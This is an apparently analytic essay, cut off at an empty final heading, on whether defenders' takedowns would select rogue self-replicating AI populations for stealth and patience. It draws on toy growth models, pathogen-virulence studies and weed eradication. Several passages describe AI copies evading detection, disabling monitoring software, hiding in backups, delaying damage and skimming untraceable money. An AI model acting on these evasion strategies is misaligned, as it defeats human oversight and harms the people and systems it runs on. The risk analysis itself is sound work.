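# Whether Selection for Stealth and Patience Makes Rogue AI Populations More or Less Dangerous

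## The question and the ideas it depends on

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running programs, sending messages, renting a server or spending money. Such an agent may also be able to start a second copy of itself on another machine, and that copy may start more. A *rogue AI population* is a set of AI agents that run and copy themselves outside anyone's authorised control. "Rogue" refers only to the missing control. The first copy may have got out of a laboratory's test, or a person may have released it on purpose, and the copies may have no aim beyond the task they started with.

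A company can stop one of its own models by switching off the servers in its data centre, but copies elsewhere are harder to stop. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that safety experts see self-copying as a key point at which a system could slip out of human control, because nobody can easily track down copies in places their creators don't know about. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenders must disable every copy.

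Suppose defenders keep finding and removing copies of a rogue AI but never get them all. The copies they miss go on to make the next copies. If those are mostly the ones that spread slowly, use few resources and attract no attention, then months of these removals, or *takedowns*, could leave a population made up almost entirely of slow, hidden copies. It is not obvious whether that population would be more or less dangerous than the fast, conspicuous one it replaced.

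### Three ways to make a copy

A working agent consists of the model's weights (the numbers, often billions, that define the model), the software that turns the model's text into actions, and the written instructions that give the agent a character and a task. Which of these the agent has to copy determines how much data it has to move and how noticeable the copying is.

Moving its weights is the most resource-intensive way for an AI to spread. Some of the largest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan, and models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them. Even a model a tenth as large fills about a terabyte. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) expects that the storage and computing power a current large model needs would make its covert spread easy to detect, but adds that better hardware and algorithms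 may change this.

An agent can avoid the transfer by installing an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. The new machine fetches the weights from a public site, as ordinary users do every day, and the agent supplies only the software and the instructions. This works even if the agent's own model is on a company's servers and the agent can't access it. The descendant then runs a different model with its parent's instructions, so it isn't strictly a copy, but this makes little difference to whoever has to remove it. No company can shut off an open-weight model, because none controls where it runs.

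An agent copies the least data when it copies only the text files that define its character and tasks. The early-2026 essay *Personality self-replicators* describes this route for OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. Even with the agent's history and to-do lists, the package is unlikely to exceed a millionth of the size of a weights file, and it uploads in about a second. The agent also needs free software and access to a language model, which usually runs on a company's servers. Depending on outside companies is a weakness, because the model's provider can refuse the agent's calls, the hosting firm can close its server, and a bank can block its payments. The essay rates such agents a lesser threat than models that copy their own weights to outside servers, but expects them to appear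 sooner.

### Natural selection among copies

A *lineage* is a copy together with all the copies descended from it, which share inherited traits. One lineage can displace another by natural selection if three conditions hold. The biologist Richard Lewontin set them out for living things, and bturtel, in *Darwin’s LLMs*, applies them to AI models:

1. Variation: the members of the population differ from one another.
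2. Inheritance: copies resemble the copy they came from.
3. Differences in copying or survival: some variants make more copies, or last longer, than others do.

None of these requires genes, or any wish to survive.

In this invented example, each copy in a fast, noisy lineage makes an average of 0.30 new copies a day, and each copy in a slow, quiet lineage makes 0.04. Both lineages lose 0.01 copies per existing copy per day to *background turnover*, the routine patching, reinstalling and replacing of machines that deletes copies whether or not anyone has noticed them. A lineage's *growth rate* is the number of new copies minus the number lost, per existing copy per day, and its *doubling time* is 0.69 divided by that rate. While nobody is searching, the noisy lineage grows at 0.29 a day and doubles every 2.4 days. The quiet one grows at 0.03 a day and doubles every 23 days, so the noisy lineage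 soon far outnumbers it.

Now let defenders begin a search on a day when each lineage has 1,000 copies. Noisy copies are easy to find, and takedowns remove 0.32 per copy per day. Quiet copies are hard to find, and takedowns remove only 0.01. The growth rates become

- noisy: 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.32 = −0.03 a day
- quiet: 0.04 − 0.01 − 0.01 = +0.02 a day

A lineage that starts with $N$ copies and grows at a constant rate $r$ has $N e^{rt}$ copies after $t$ days, which gives roughly these numbers:

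| Days since the search began | Fast, noisy copies | Slow, quiet copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 7,400 |
| 230 | 1 | 100,000 |

By day 100, more than 99% of copies belong to the quiet lineage. The mix changes because defenders remove the other lineage faster, not because any copy changes its behaviour. How fast the ratio between the lineages changes depends only on the gap between their growth rates, here 0.05 a day. If a better search lowered both rates by the same amount, so that both lineages were shrinking, the ratio would change just as quickly, and the population would become stealthier as it got smaller.

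The example assumes that the lineages differ and that copies inherit the difference. How closely real copies would meet those conditions depends partly on how they copy themselves. Exact copies of a weights file carry no variation, as Hintze points out, but an agent that consists of text files can pass on every edit to those files.

Selection by takedown also differs from developers choosing which model to build on. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call selection a "breeder" scenario when humans set the standard and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario when it arises in an open environment. A rogue population fits the "ecosystem" scenario even though people remove copies, because they don't choose which copies reproduce and can remove only those they notice. According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026), their critic Boudry accepts that uncontrolled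 evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but he disagrees with them about how close it is.

### Stealth, patience and frugality

Under the heading of stealth, bturtel suggests that escaped AIs might limit their use of resources and replicate slowly to avoid triggering an investigation. This combines three traits, and it helps to name each one.

- *Stealth* is a low chance, per copy and per day, that people or their tools notice the copy.
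- *Patience* is copying and gathering resources more slowly than the agent could.
- *Frugality* is running on little computing power, money or network traffic.

Stealth and frugality usually go together because the same *visible activity* (copying, spending, network use) makes a lineage grow and also exposes it. But a copy can have one without the other. A copy that runs up a large bill in a cloud account nobody audits is stealthy without being frugal, while one on an old phone that sends spam to every contact is frugal but not at all stealthy. A copy can also be stealthy by looking ordinary. According to *Personality self-replicators*, an agent that does no visible harm would pass for "just another cloud-hosted web app". Such a copy might stay hidden while spreading fairly fast.

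Patience is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because it depends on what the agent could have done. Nolan reports that Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, expects a self-copying AI built on small models to spread slowly and be hard to stamp out. "Slowly" here means that the number of infected devices doubles every few days, which is close to the unhindered pace of the *noisy* lineage above. If weak hardware held the copies back, they would be slow without being patient, and would speed up as soon as better hardware or better small models came along, whereas a patient lineage could speed up at once.

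### Four measures of danger

People who call one population "more dangerous" than another may have any of four things in mind:

1. the harm it does per month, such as stolen money, used-up computing time or disrupted services;
2. the most resources it ever holds;
3. the chance that people can still remove it, which falls as the population approaches *entrenchment*, the state in which removing all of it is impossible or costs more than people will pay;
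4. the chance of an irreversible loss of human control.

Loss of human control differs in kind from damage, however large. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophic risks, which may affect roughly a tenth of the world's people but leave room for recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity never regains its full potential. They class the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI as existential. A rogue population could do appalling damage for a month and then disappear, leaving humans in control. Entrenchment doesn't by itself mean that humans lose control either. *Personality self-replicators* draws a comparison with computer viruses, which waste money and time and erode trust year after year but don't threaten civilisation.

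The measures can give very different results for the two lineages. Suppose each noisy copy does $500 of damage a month and uses a whole graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), while each quiet copy does $2 of damage and uses a hundredth of a processor. On the day the search begins, the noisy lineage costs its victims $500,000 a month and the quiet one $2,000, so the quiet lineage is 250 times safer by the first measure.

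By the third measure, the quiet lineage is worse. The current search will eliminate the noisy lineage in about eight months but will never eliminate the quiet one. To make the quiet lineage shrink, defenders would have to remove more than 3% of its copies per day, three times the current rate. They would first have to realize that the current rate is too low, which is hard because they rarely detect the copies.

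Which lineage has more resources depends on the date. The noisy lineage holds 1,000 processors when the search begins and fewer every day after that. The quiet lineage starts with ten and, if nothing changes, reaches 1,000 around day 230. By then it does about $200,000 of harm a month, less than half of what the noisy lineage did in its worst month, but it would exceed that peak if it kept growing for another seven weeks.

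The arithmetic does not help with the fourth measure, which depends on whether the population ever reaches a *critical size*. This is the number of copies or amount of resources at which the population can do something it could not do before, such as sustain itself or cause a catastrophe. A few hundred copies with money and access to the right systems might be past that threshold even if ten thousand idle copies on household gadgets might be nowhere near it.

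### No known case, and two positions

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a self-sustaining rogue AI population. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Anthropic's October 2026 paper on self-copying by small models: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training of its own models. The search found four break-ins into outside systems, all during cybersecurity tests and already known to the company, and nothing else similar or worse. One company's records can't rule out copies of open-weight models running elsewhere, and a very stealthy population would probably go unreported. Evidence about how a rogue population would behave therefore has to come from simple models, computer worms and intrusions, diseases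 and invasive species, and experiments and incidents with AI systems.

One view is that selection for stealth and patience makes a rogue population less dangerous, because slow copies stay few for longer, do little damage in the meantime, and give people time to build defences. bturtel similarly argues that an early outbreak, while AI still depends on people, might be the best case, since it could prompt people to develop detectors and countermeasures while they still have the advantage.

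The opposing view is that the same traits make the population more dangerous. Hidden copies have time to spread to more places than anyone can clean and to gather resources unseen. Because they do little visible harm, people feel little urgency to look for them.

The two positions differ on four points. The first is whether takedowns favour slow copies at all, because if they don't, the hidden population may never form. The second is how long hidden software lasts before discovery or background turnover removes it. The third is whether a population can gather power without the visible activity that would expose it. The fourth is whether delay helps the defenders or the copies more.

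## The case that slow, hidden populations are less dangerous

The simplest reason to worry less about slow copies is that there are fewer of them. Other reasons are that an early outbreak would give warning and that a hidden copy can do only limited harm without exposing itself.

### Fewer copies at any given date

If nobody intervened, one copy from the fast, noisy lineage in the earlier example, growing at 0.29 a day, would have 10,000 descendants after 32 days. One copy from the slow, quiet lineage, growing at 0.03 a day, would have two or three by then and would take 307 days to reach 10,000. The gap in resources is wider, because each quiet copy uses only a hundredth of a graphics processor. The quiet lineage would need a million copies, and 460 days, to use as many processors as 10,000 noisy copies.

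A small population also has fewer chances to do something unusually bad. Suppose each copy has a tiny chance per day of finding a working password for a power company's control system. By day 32 the noisy lineage has had about 34,000 copy-days to find one, and the quiet lineage about 50. Defenders also have extra months to patch machines and build detectors, though how much this helps depends on whether they or the AIs use the time better.

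This advantage holds when the lineages are compared on the same date, but not when they are compared at the same size. By the time the quiet lineage reaches 10,000 copies, it has accumulated about 330,000 copy-days, ten times as many as the noisy lineage had at that size. The comparison also assumes that nobody could have stopped the noisy lineage, although a search did stop it in the earlier example.

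### An early outbreak as a warning

bturtel, who expects escaped AIs to copy slowly and use little, explains in *Darwin's LLMs* why an early escape might be the best case. As long as AI needs people to build and run its hardware, an AI that ruined its hosts would ruin itself. An early escape might therefore produce hidden programs that lie low while nudging people to build more computing infrastructure. The worst case in the essay is a late escape, at a time when AI no longer needs people and they still have no defences. The defences that an early one might prompt include detectors for dangerous circuits in a model's weights, forecasts that flag rising risks, and "digital antibodies" that neutralise rogue behaviour.

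The essay supports these predictions with biological analogies, without a model or data. Its hopeful case also depends on somebody noticing the outbreak, but copies that are reassuring because they do almost no visible harm also give almost no warning.

The warning is more plausible if the population starts out mixed. Defenders would catch the noisy copies first and could study them. Lineages with a recent common ancestor share much of their software, so the captured copies might show defenders how to find the hidden ones. If the first escaped copies were already quiet, defenders would have no noisy copies to study. bturtel's early outbreak is also not harmless, since programs that covertly steer investment in data centres would have considerable influence.

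### Why hiding should restrain harm

A rogue AI copy that empties a bank account or crashes a hospital's server gives people a reason to investigate, so copies that avoid such harm are likely to last longer and leave more descendants. Over many takedowns, the population should come to do less of the harm that people notice, whatever its members are trying to achieve. Dependence on human-run machines should also favor less destructive copies, because a copy that wrecks the machine it runs on can't make more copies from it.

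Both arguments use ideas from the study of *virulence*, the harm that a pathogen does to its host. For much of the twentieth century, biologists expected pathogens to evolve towards harmlessness, because a dead host can't spread them. bturtel's remark that "viruses tend toward lower lethality" reflects this idea. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* (Kun, Hubai and colleagues, 2023) lists cases that don't fit. HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland and became more virulent in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands, while smallpox grew deadlier over centuries.

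The theory that replaced the old idea starts from the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects when all the others are susceptible. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains it as the rate at which an infected host causes new infections, multiplied by the average length of an infection:

$$R_0 = \frac{\text{transmission rate}}{\text{recovery rate} + \text{background death rate} + \text{death rate caused by the infection}}$$

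If a strain could kill fewer hosts without changing anything else, its $R_0$ would rise, and selection would favor harmless strains. But a pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host usually spreads more easily and does more damage. In the following invented example, recovery and background deaths together end infections at a rate of 0.10 per infected host per day.

| Strain | New infections per day | Deaths it causes per day | $R_0$ |
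|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 / 0.10 = 1.0 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.20 = 2.0 |
| Deadly | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.0 |

The medium strain wins because the deadly one kills four times as fast but spreads only a quarter faster. This result depends on transmission levelling off as the death rate rises. If transmission kept rising in step with the death rate, the deadly strain would cause 1.3 new infections a day, its $R_0$ would be 2.6, and it would win. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* states the general rule that a straight-line trade-off leads to maximum virulence, while one that levels off leads to intermediate virulence.

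For a rogue AI population, the host is a machine and the transmission rate is the number of new copies per copy per day. Takedowns replace recovery, background turnover replaces background deaths, and the last term counts copies that ruin their own machines. Before the search in the earlier example, the noisy lineage had an $R_0$ of 0.30 / 0.01 = 30 and the quiet one had 4. The search cut these to 0.9 and 2, which left only the noisy lineage below 1, the level under which a lineage shrinks.

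*Death is overrated* (Kennedy 2023) finds that the death of hosts does little to restrain a pathogen's harmfulness unless the pathogen is already very lethal. If a virus kills one infected host in a thousand, roughly like influenza, its death rate would have to rise at least tenfold to cancel the benefit of a 1% gain in transmission. By the same arithmetic, if copies in one rogue lineage wreck one machine in a thousand, a variant that wrecked one in a hundred but copied 1% faster would still have a slight advantage. Dependence on working machines therefore does little to limit the harm done by a lineage that seldom breaks them.

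Detection is a stronger restraint. If an infection keeps its host at home one day in five, it loses a fifth of its chances to spread, even if nobody dies. People with flu-like illness in the 2009 pandemic cut their daily contacts by 75%, according to one study Kennedy cites. In the human and animal studies Kennedy gathered, changes in behaviour after detection typically reduced a pathogen's transmission as much as killing 20% to 80% of its hosts would. Kennedy suggests that detecting more infections could itself select for milder pathogens.

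This is the best support that biology gives to the idea that hiding restrains harm, although Kennedy expects the theory to be hard to test by experiment. Detection restrains a pathogen only weakly if people detect few infections, do little in response, or detect most infections after the host has passed them on. The restraint also requires that more harmful infections be more likely to be detected, so a lineage that got better at concealing its damage would escape it without becoming milder.

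$R_0$ determines which strain wins once the competing strains have reached equilibrium with their hosts. A rogue population spreading into millions of uninfected machines would be far from equilibrium, and until it got there, the faster-growing lineage would make up an increasing share of the population even if its $R_0$ were lower.

The dependence argument also has a problem, because damage to shared infrastructure hurts every lineage that uses it. A lineage that avoided crashing a region's power grid would gain no advantage over a careless rival, since both would lose their machines if the rival crashed it. Competition on a single machine puts a restrained lineage at a further disadvantage. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* (Mackinnon, Gandon and Read, 2008) describes mouse experiments in which more virulent malaria strains suppressed or even excluded milder ones during the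 acute phase of a shared infection. If two rogue lineages shared a server, the one that used less processor time would leave more for the other.

### Myxoma virus in rabbits

Myxoma virus is the textbook case of a pathogen that became milder. It causes a harmless skin tumour in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but a lethal disease in European rabbits. In 1950 researchers released it at five sites in south-eastern Australia, where European rabbits were a major pest. The virus appeared to die out, then re-emerged in December and spread across much of the region. The released strain killed up to 99.8% of the rabbits it infected.

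*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tracked the virus after its release. They injected each field sample into a small group of laboratory rabbits, usually five or six, and graded it by how many died and how quickly. Grade 1 strains, including the one released, killed nearly every rabbit within about 13 days and soon became rare. Grade 3 strains, which killed 70% to 95% of rabbits in two and a half to four weeks, were the most common for the next 30 years. Mosquitoes carry the virus from one rabbit's skin to another's, so a rabbit that lived longer with infectious skin infected more of its neighbours. The mildest strain that researchers tested for mosquito transmission spread poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems quickly controlled it.

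Anderson and May's 1982 analysis made this history the main example of the trade-off. As Mackinnon and colleagues recount, the more lethal strains lasted longer in surviving rabbits. A more virulent strain therefore had a higher death rate but a lower recovery rate, both of which are in the formula's denominator. Anderson and May assumed that all strains had the same transmission and that 1.1% of rabbits died of other causes each day. Under those assumptions, $R_0$ was highest at an intermediate level of virulence.

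The rabbit virus example is less reassuring about rogue AI than its reputation suggests. The "intermediate" strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected. Selection stopped lowering virulence once further reductions no longer helped the virus spread, regardless of how much the rabbits could tolerate.

The virus did not stay at that level, and the rabbits evolved too. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers infected previously unexposed rabbits with one grade 3 strain, and the share that died fell from 90% to 26% over seven years of annual epidemics. Later viruses were harsher. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) compared samples from the 1950s and the 1990s in laboratory rabbits with no resistance, and most of the 1990s samples caused a lethal collapse of the immune system resembling septic shock. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr,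 Cattadori and colleagues (2022) tested five samples from 2012 in fully susceptible rabbits. Three killed every animal within 13 days, though another was considerably weaker. They warn against comparing modern grades directly with the old ones because the disease has changed.

Rabbit resistance doesn't fully explain what happened. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* found that resistance rose in steps that reflected the insects carrying the virus, the density of rabbits and their food supply, rather than steadily as rabbit and virus adapted to each other.

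In Penn State's *Viruses up their game in arms race with immune system*, the biologist Andrew Read explains that the virus responded to rabbits' resistance by evolving ways to suppress their immune response directly "instead of hiding" from it. A rogue lineage could similarly disable the monitoring software on its machine. Takedowns would favour that trait as much as they favour restraint, because either one lets a copy last longer.

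### Marek's disease and a leaky vaccine

Marek's disease, a viral cancer of chickens, is a more direct test of what happens when something removes the penalty for harm. Until the 1950s it mostly caused mild paralysis and rarely killed, but some of today's strains kill every unvaccinated bird. Since 1970 farmers have used "leaky" vaccines, which keep a bird alive but don't stop it from catching the virus and passing it on.

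Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, vaccinated half of 200 day-old chicks. Eight days later they infected each chick with one of five strains of a virus, giving each strain to 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated birds. They then measured the virus in the dust that the birds shed. Among unvaccinated birds, the least virulent strain killed 60% over two months, while the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days, before they had shed much virus. The vaccine prevented most deaths and lowered the amount of virus in the dust at any one time, but the birds lived so much longer that the total amount they shed of the deadliest strain rose by several orders of magnitude and overtook that of the least virulent.

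A second experiment tested whether this virus would reach other birds. For each of the three deadliest strains, the researchers housed ten vaccinated, infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones, and did the same with ten unvaccinated, infected birds. With the two most lethal strains, the unvaccinated carriers all died within ten days and infected none of their companions. The vaccinated carriers survived for 30 days or more, and all of their companions caught the virus and died of it.

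The experiments show that a leaky vaccine can keep alive strains that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to spread. Read and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that vaccination created those strains. Farmers also halved the lifespan of meat chickens over the same era, which alone would favour a faster-killing virus. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, question how widely the result applies, because the underlying theory relies on one particular form of the trade-off and omits other possible evolutionary paths. In a later experiment reported in *Livestock disease resilience*, unvaccinated birds fell ill less often after exposure to vaccinated carriers than after exposure to unvaccinated carriers.

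Some ordinary computing practices resemble a leaky vaccine. Suppose a cloud service starts automatically restarting crashed servers from a saved image that contains a hidden copy. A copy that crashes its server now loses a few minutes instead of destroying itself, so clumsy or greedy copies survive alongside careful ones. Measures that delete copies or stop them from spreading don't have this side effect, just as a vaccine that blocks transmission doesn't help more virulent strains survive.

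### Harm that selection leaves alone

In both the rabbits and the chickens, selection worked against virulence only where virulence cut infections short. When the harm comes later, that selection is weak or absent. Kun and colleagues point out that deaths from COVID-19 don't shorten the infectious period, so the virus loses little or no transmission by killing its host. The trade-off between virulence and transmission therefore gives no reason to expect the virus to become milder.

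The quiet lineage shows how much timing matters. Each copy faces a 2% chance of loss per day, lasts 50 days on average and makes two new copies in that time. Suppose every copy eventually does something so damaging that defenders are certain to find and delete it. If each copy does this on its 10th day, it makes only 0.36 new copies on average first, and the lineage dies out. If each waits until its 200th day, the average is 1.96, about 2% fewer than before. Takedowns would therefore quickly eliminate copies that do their damage early but hardly affect copies that do the same damage late.

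Selection also doesn't act against harm that nobody can trace, and may even favour it. Suppose a copy skims a few cents from each of a hundred thousand accounts, and the owners either don't notice or blame their bank. The thefts don't make the copy more likely to be taken down, and if it spends the money on renting servers, it copies itself faster. Lineages that steal this way will then grow faster than those that don't.

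Better investigation can restore some of the restraint. If defenders who catch one copy can use it to identify its relatives, a lineage may lose far more than one old copy when that copy does damage on day 200. That would favour lineages whose members go longer without causing damage, but only to the extent that people can trace the damage to the software that caused it. Investigation also can't select against harm that hasn't happened yet. A hidden copy with the skills and access to cause a catastrophe is as likely to be taken down as a harmless one, as long as it hasn't used them and they don't make it easier to notice.

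## The case that slow, hidden populations are more dangerous

Takedowns don't select against harm that copies have yet to do, so a population that does almost no harm this year could still do great damage later. People who see hidden populations as the greater danger add that by then nobody may be able to remove them. Even a determined search would miss the copies that hide best, which could then wait for a better moment to act.

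AI developers already test for some of the abilities involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls its threat model "autonomous replication and adaptation". According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use this or similar threat models in their safety tests. These threat models mainly cover the abilities to acquire resources, self-replicate and self-improve.

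Those abilities determine whether a population could get started, but how well it hides also affects whether people could remove it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes copies that use up resources and disrupt other services, but calls copies that conceal themselves and persist across groups of servers "more concerning". Grey and Segerie expect that copies better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the rest.

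None of these works measures how hard a hidden population would be to remove. The closest evidence comes from efforts to contain diseases and eradicate invasive species.

### Why nobody may pay for a search

Visible incidents get a response. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sceptics replied that the agents had been pursuing goals set by people. Both sides were responding to a break-in that somebody had noticed, and a quiet population might never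 cause an incident that anyone notices. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

Even if people knew about a quiet population, they might decide that removing it wasn't worth the money. The 1,000 quiet copies in the earlier example each do $2 of damage a month, or $24,000 a year in total. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the present cost of that damage continuing forever would be $24,000 / 0.05 = $480,000. If the copies could be on any of 50 million devices and checking each device costs $1, one complete search would cost $50 million, about a hundred times the damage it could prevent. The 1,000 noisy copies do $6 million of damage a year, which has a present cost of $120 million, so the same search would be worth paying for.

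The quiet population would then be entrenched *because* it did so little damage.

This calculation leaves out growth, which would soon make the $24,000 figure out of date, and it leaves out catastrophes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, enough to justify the search. But defenders would struggle to estimate that chance from a few captured copies that had done almost nothing.

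Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they try to predict whether a handful of cases will become a major epidemic. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2016) conclude in *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics* that forecasters in the earliest stages need to find infected people who don't yet have symptoms as well as those who do.

### Diseases that spread before symptoms

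The best evidence that stealth makes a spreading population harder to control comes from *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004). The paper models when health workers could stop an outbreak without a vaccine or treatment, by isolating people who have symptoms and by tracing and quarantining their contacts. In the model, success depends on $R_0$ and on $\theta$, the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms.

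Suppose health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear, and isolation prevents a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the infections those people would otherwise have gone on to cause. The average number of new infections per infected person falls from $R_0$ to

$$R = R_0(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\theta)$$

With perfect isolation, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $R = R_0\theta$. The outbreak then shrinks only if $\theta < 1/R_0$, which means the average person infects fewer than one other before showing symptoms. For a disease with an $R_0$ of 5, isolation alone works only if less than a fifth of transmission happens without symptoms.

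Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four diseases from published studies:

| Disease | $R_0$ | Transmission without symptoms | Predicted effect of the two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | under 11% | effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | isolation and tracing together succeed |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30% to 50% | control is very difficult |
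| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | over 80% | little effect early in the epidemic |

HIV is the closest of the four to a slow, hidden population, since an infected person can go for years without recognisable illness. Its $R_0$ is probably lower than smallpox's, yet it is much harder to contain. Suppose smallpox has an $R_0$ of 4 with 20% of transmission occurring before symptoms, and HIV has an $R_0$ of 2 with 80% occurring without symptoms. Perfectly isolating everyone with symptoms would cut $R$ to 0.8 for smallpox, ending the outbreak, but only to 1.6 for HIV, so that epidemic would keep growing.

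The SARS epidemic of 2002–2004 killed about 800 people before health workers contained it, whereas COVID-19 killed millions and its virus still circulates. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues name transmission by people without symptoms as a key reason for the difference.

The same test works for the two invented AI lineages, with discovery by defenders in place of symptoms. Without takedowns, $R_0$ is 30 for the noisy lineage and 4 for the quiet one. Defenders find noisy copies so fast that only 3.0% of the lineage's potential copying happens before discovery. That is just under the limit of 1/30, or 3.3%, so the noisy lineage shrinks. The quiet lineage does 50% of its potential copying before discovery, and its limit is 25%, so it keeps growing even though defenders immediately delete every copy they notice.

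Tracing could help defenders find more of the quiet copies, because a captured copy may hold records of where it came from and where it sent its descendants. But half of the quiet copies disappear through background turnover before anyone notices them, so defenders never examine their records. In the model, contact tracing helps most at intermediate $\theta$, where it can cut transmission by up to a further factor of four. When $\theta$ is very high, neither tracing nor isolation has much effect.

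Eradication campaigns fit this pattern. Smallpox gave nearly everyone it infected a distinctive rash, so health workers could find cases and vaccinate the people around them. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, and only about one in 200 causes permanent paralysis, so the virus can pass through many people before a doctor sees a case. The global campaign against polio began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but the wild virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. War has also slowed the campaign by keeping vaccinators out of some areas, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally regains its ability to cause outbreaks.

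This evidence is much stronger for stealth than for patience. Thompson and colleagues point out that when each infection quickly leads to the next, health workers have less time to intervene and contact tracing is less effective. A slow disease is easier to control in that respect, if people can find it. They add that widespread testing can reveal infections without symptoms, as it did on an unprecedented scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. The equivalent for a rogue AI population would be a scan that recognised copies by their files or network traffic, even when they were doing no harm. If such a scan worked, a quiet lineage would lose much of its protection but would still spread slowly.

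### What makes an invasive species permanent

After the Hugging Face attack, *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) proposed invasive species as a guide to the risks of an AI escape. The comparison is useful because governments have often tried to eradicate invasive populations, and they have usually had to search for the members one by one.

Large infestations are much harder to eradicate than small ones. Rejmánek and Pitcairn's 2002 analysis of weed eradication in California is the usual source for this. In EPPO's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), the European plant-health organisation gives these success rates for Californian attempts:

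- under 1 hectare (about two and a half acres): almost always successful
- 1 to 100 hectares: about 30%
- 100 to 1,000 hectares: about 25%

*Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* cites Rejmánek and Pitcairn's analysis of 53 infestations of 18 species for a much lower eradication rate, about 50%, between 0.1 and 1 hectare, but gives the same rate of about 25% for the largest areas. In either version, the odds of eradication have fallen a long way by the time a weed covers a small farm. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* cites an earlier finding that national park managers were unlikely to eradicate infestations larger than one hectare, and suggests that the true threshold may be even lower.

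Area matters so much because people have to search all of it. The method that EPPO summarises estimates the effort of eradication as

$$\text{effort} = A \times (L + D + B + C)$$

where $A$ is the area to survey, and the other letters are scores for logistics, how hard the weed is to detect, its biology and how hard it is to kill. Ten plants scattered over 1,000 hectares can therefore take far more work than a thousand plants in one field. For a rogue AI population, $A$ would be the number of machines that might contain a copy, like the 50 million devices in the earlier calculation. A thousand copies in one company's data centre would be a much smaller problem than a thousand copies on phones and rented servers in 60 countries.

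A population spread across borders is also harder to control, because each government or company can usually inspect only its own machines. EPPO warns that a weed programme is more likely to fail the more agencies it involves. The population of copies that Air and colleagues describe has no owner and no single off switch, so defenders would need many agencies to cooperate.

Seeds make eradication harder still, because a programme has to continue until no plants or viable seeds remain. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* lists long-lived seeds and large infestations among the most commonly cited obstacles. In the New Zealand programmes, the number and area of infestations known at the start had no effect on progress, but discovering new ones later slowed it. A copy of an AI agent in an old backup or on a disconnected drive would resemble a seed, because it would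 use no processor time and send no traffic until somebody restored the backup or plugged in the drive.

The evidence on delay is less consistent. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* found that campaigns were likely to succeed if they started within about four years of the organism's arrival or detection, and unlikely to succeed after that. But a 2012 paper in *Biological Invasions* tested reaction time, knowledge of the organism, location on an island and the extent of the infestation, and found that only the last was significantly related to success. Delay may therefore matter mainly because it gives an organism time to spread.

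If so, a slow population isn't necessarily harder to remove just because it is older. When nobody is searching, the quiet lineage grows about a tenth as fast as the noisy one, so it will be smaller at discovery unless it stays hidden nearly ten times as long.

The Asian longhorn beetle paper also lists the traits that make a pest a good target for eradication: it reproduces and spreads slowly, is easy to detect at low density, and lives on only a few kinds of host. The quiet lineage reproduces and spreads slowly, but it is hard to detect at low density. Its range of hosts depends on how many kinds of device can run it, and an agent that used a company's model over the internet could run on almost any connected device.

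### What an incomplete clean-up leaves behind

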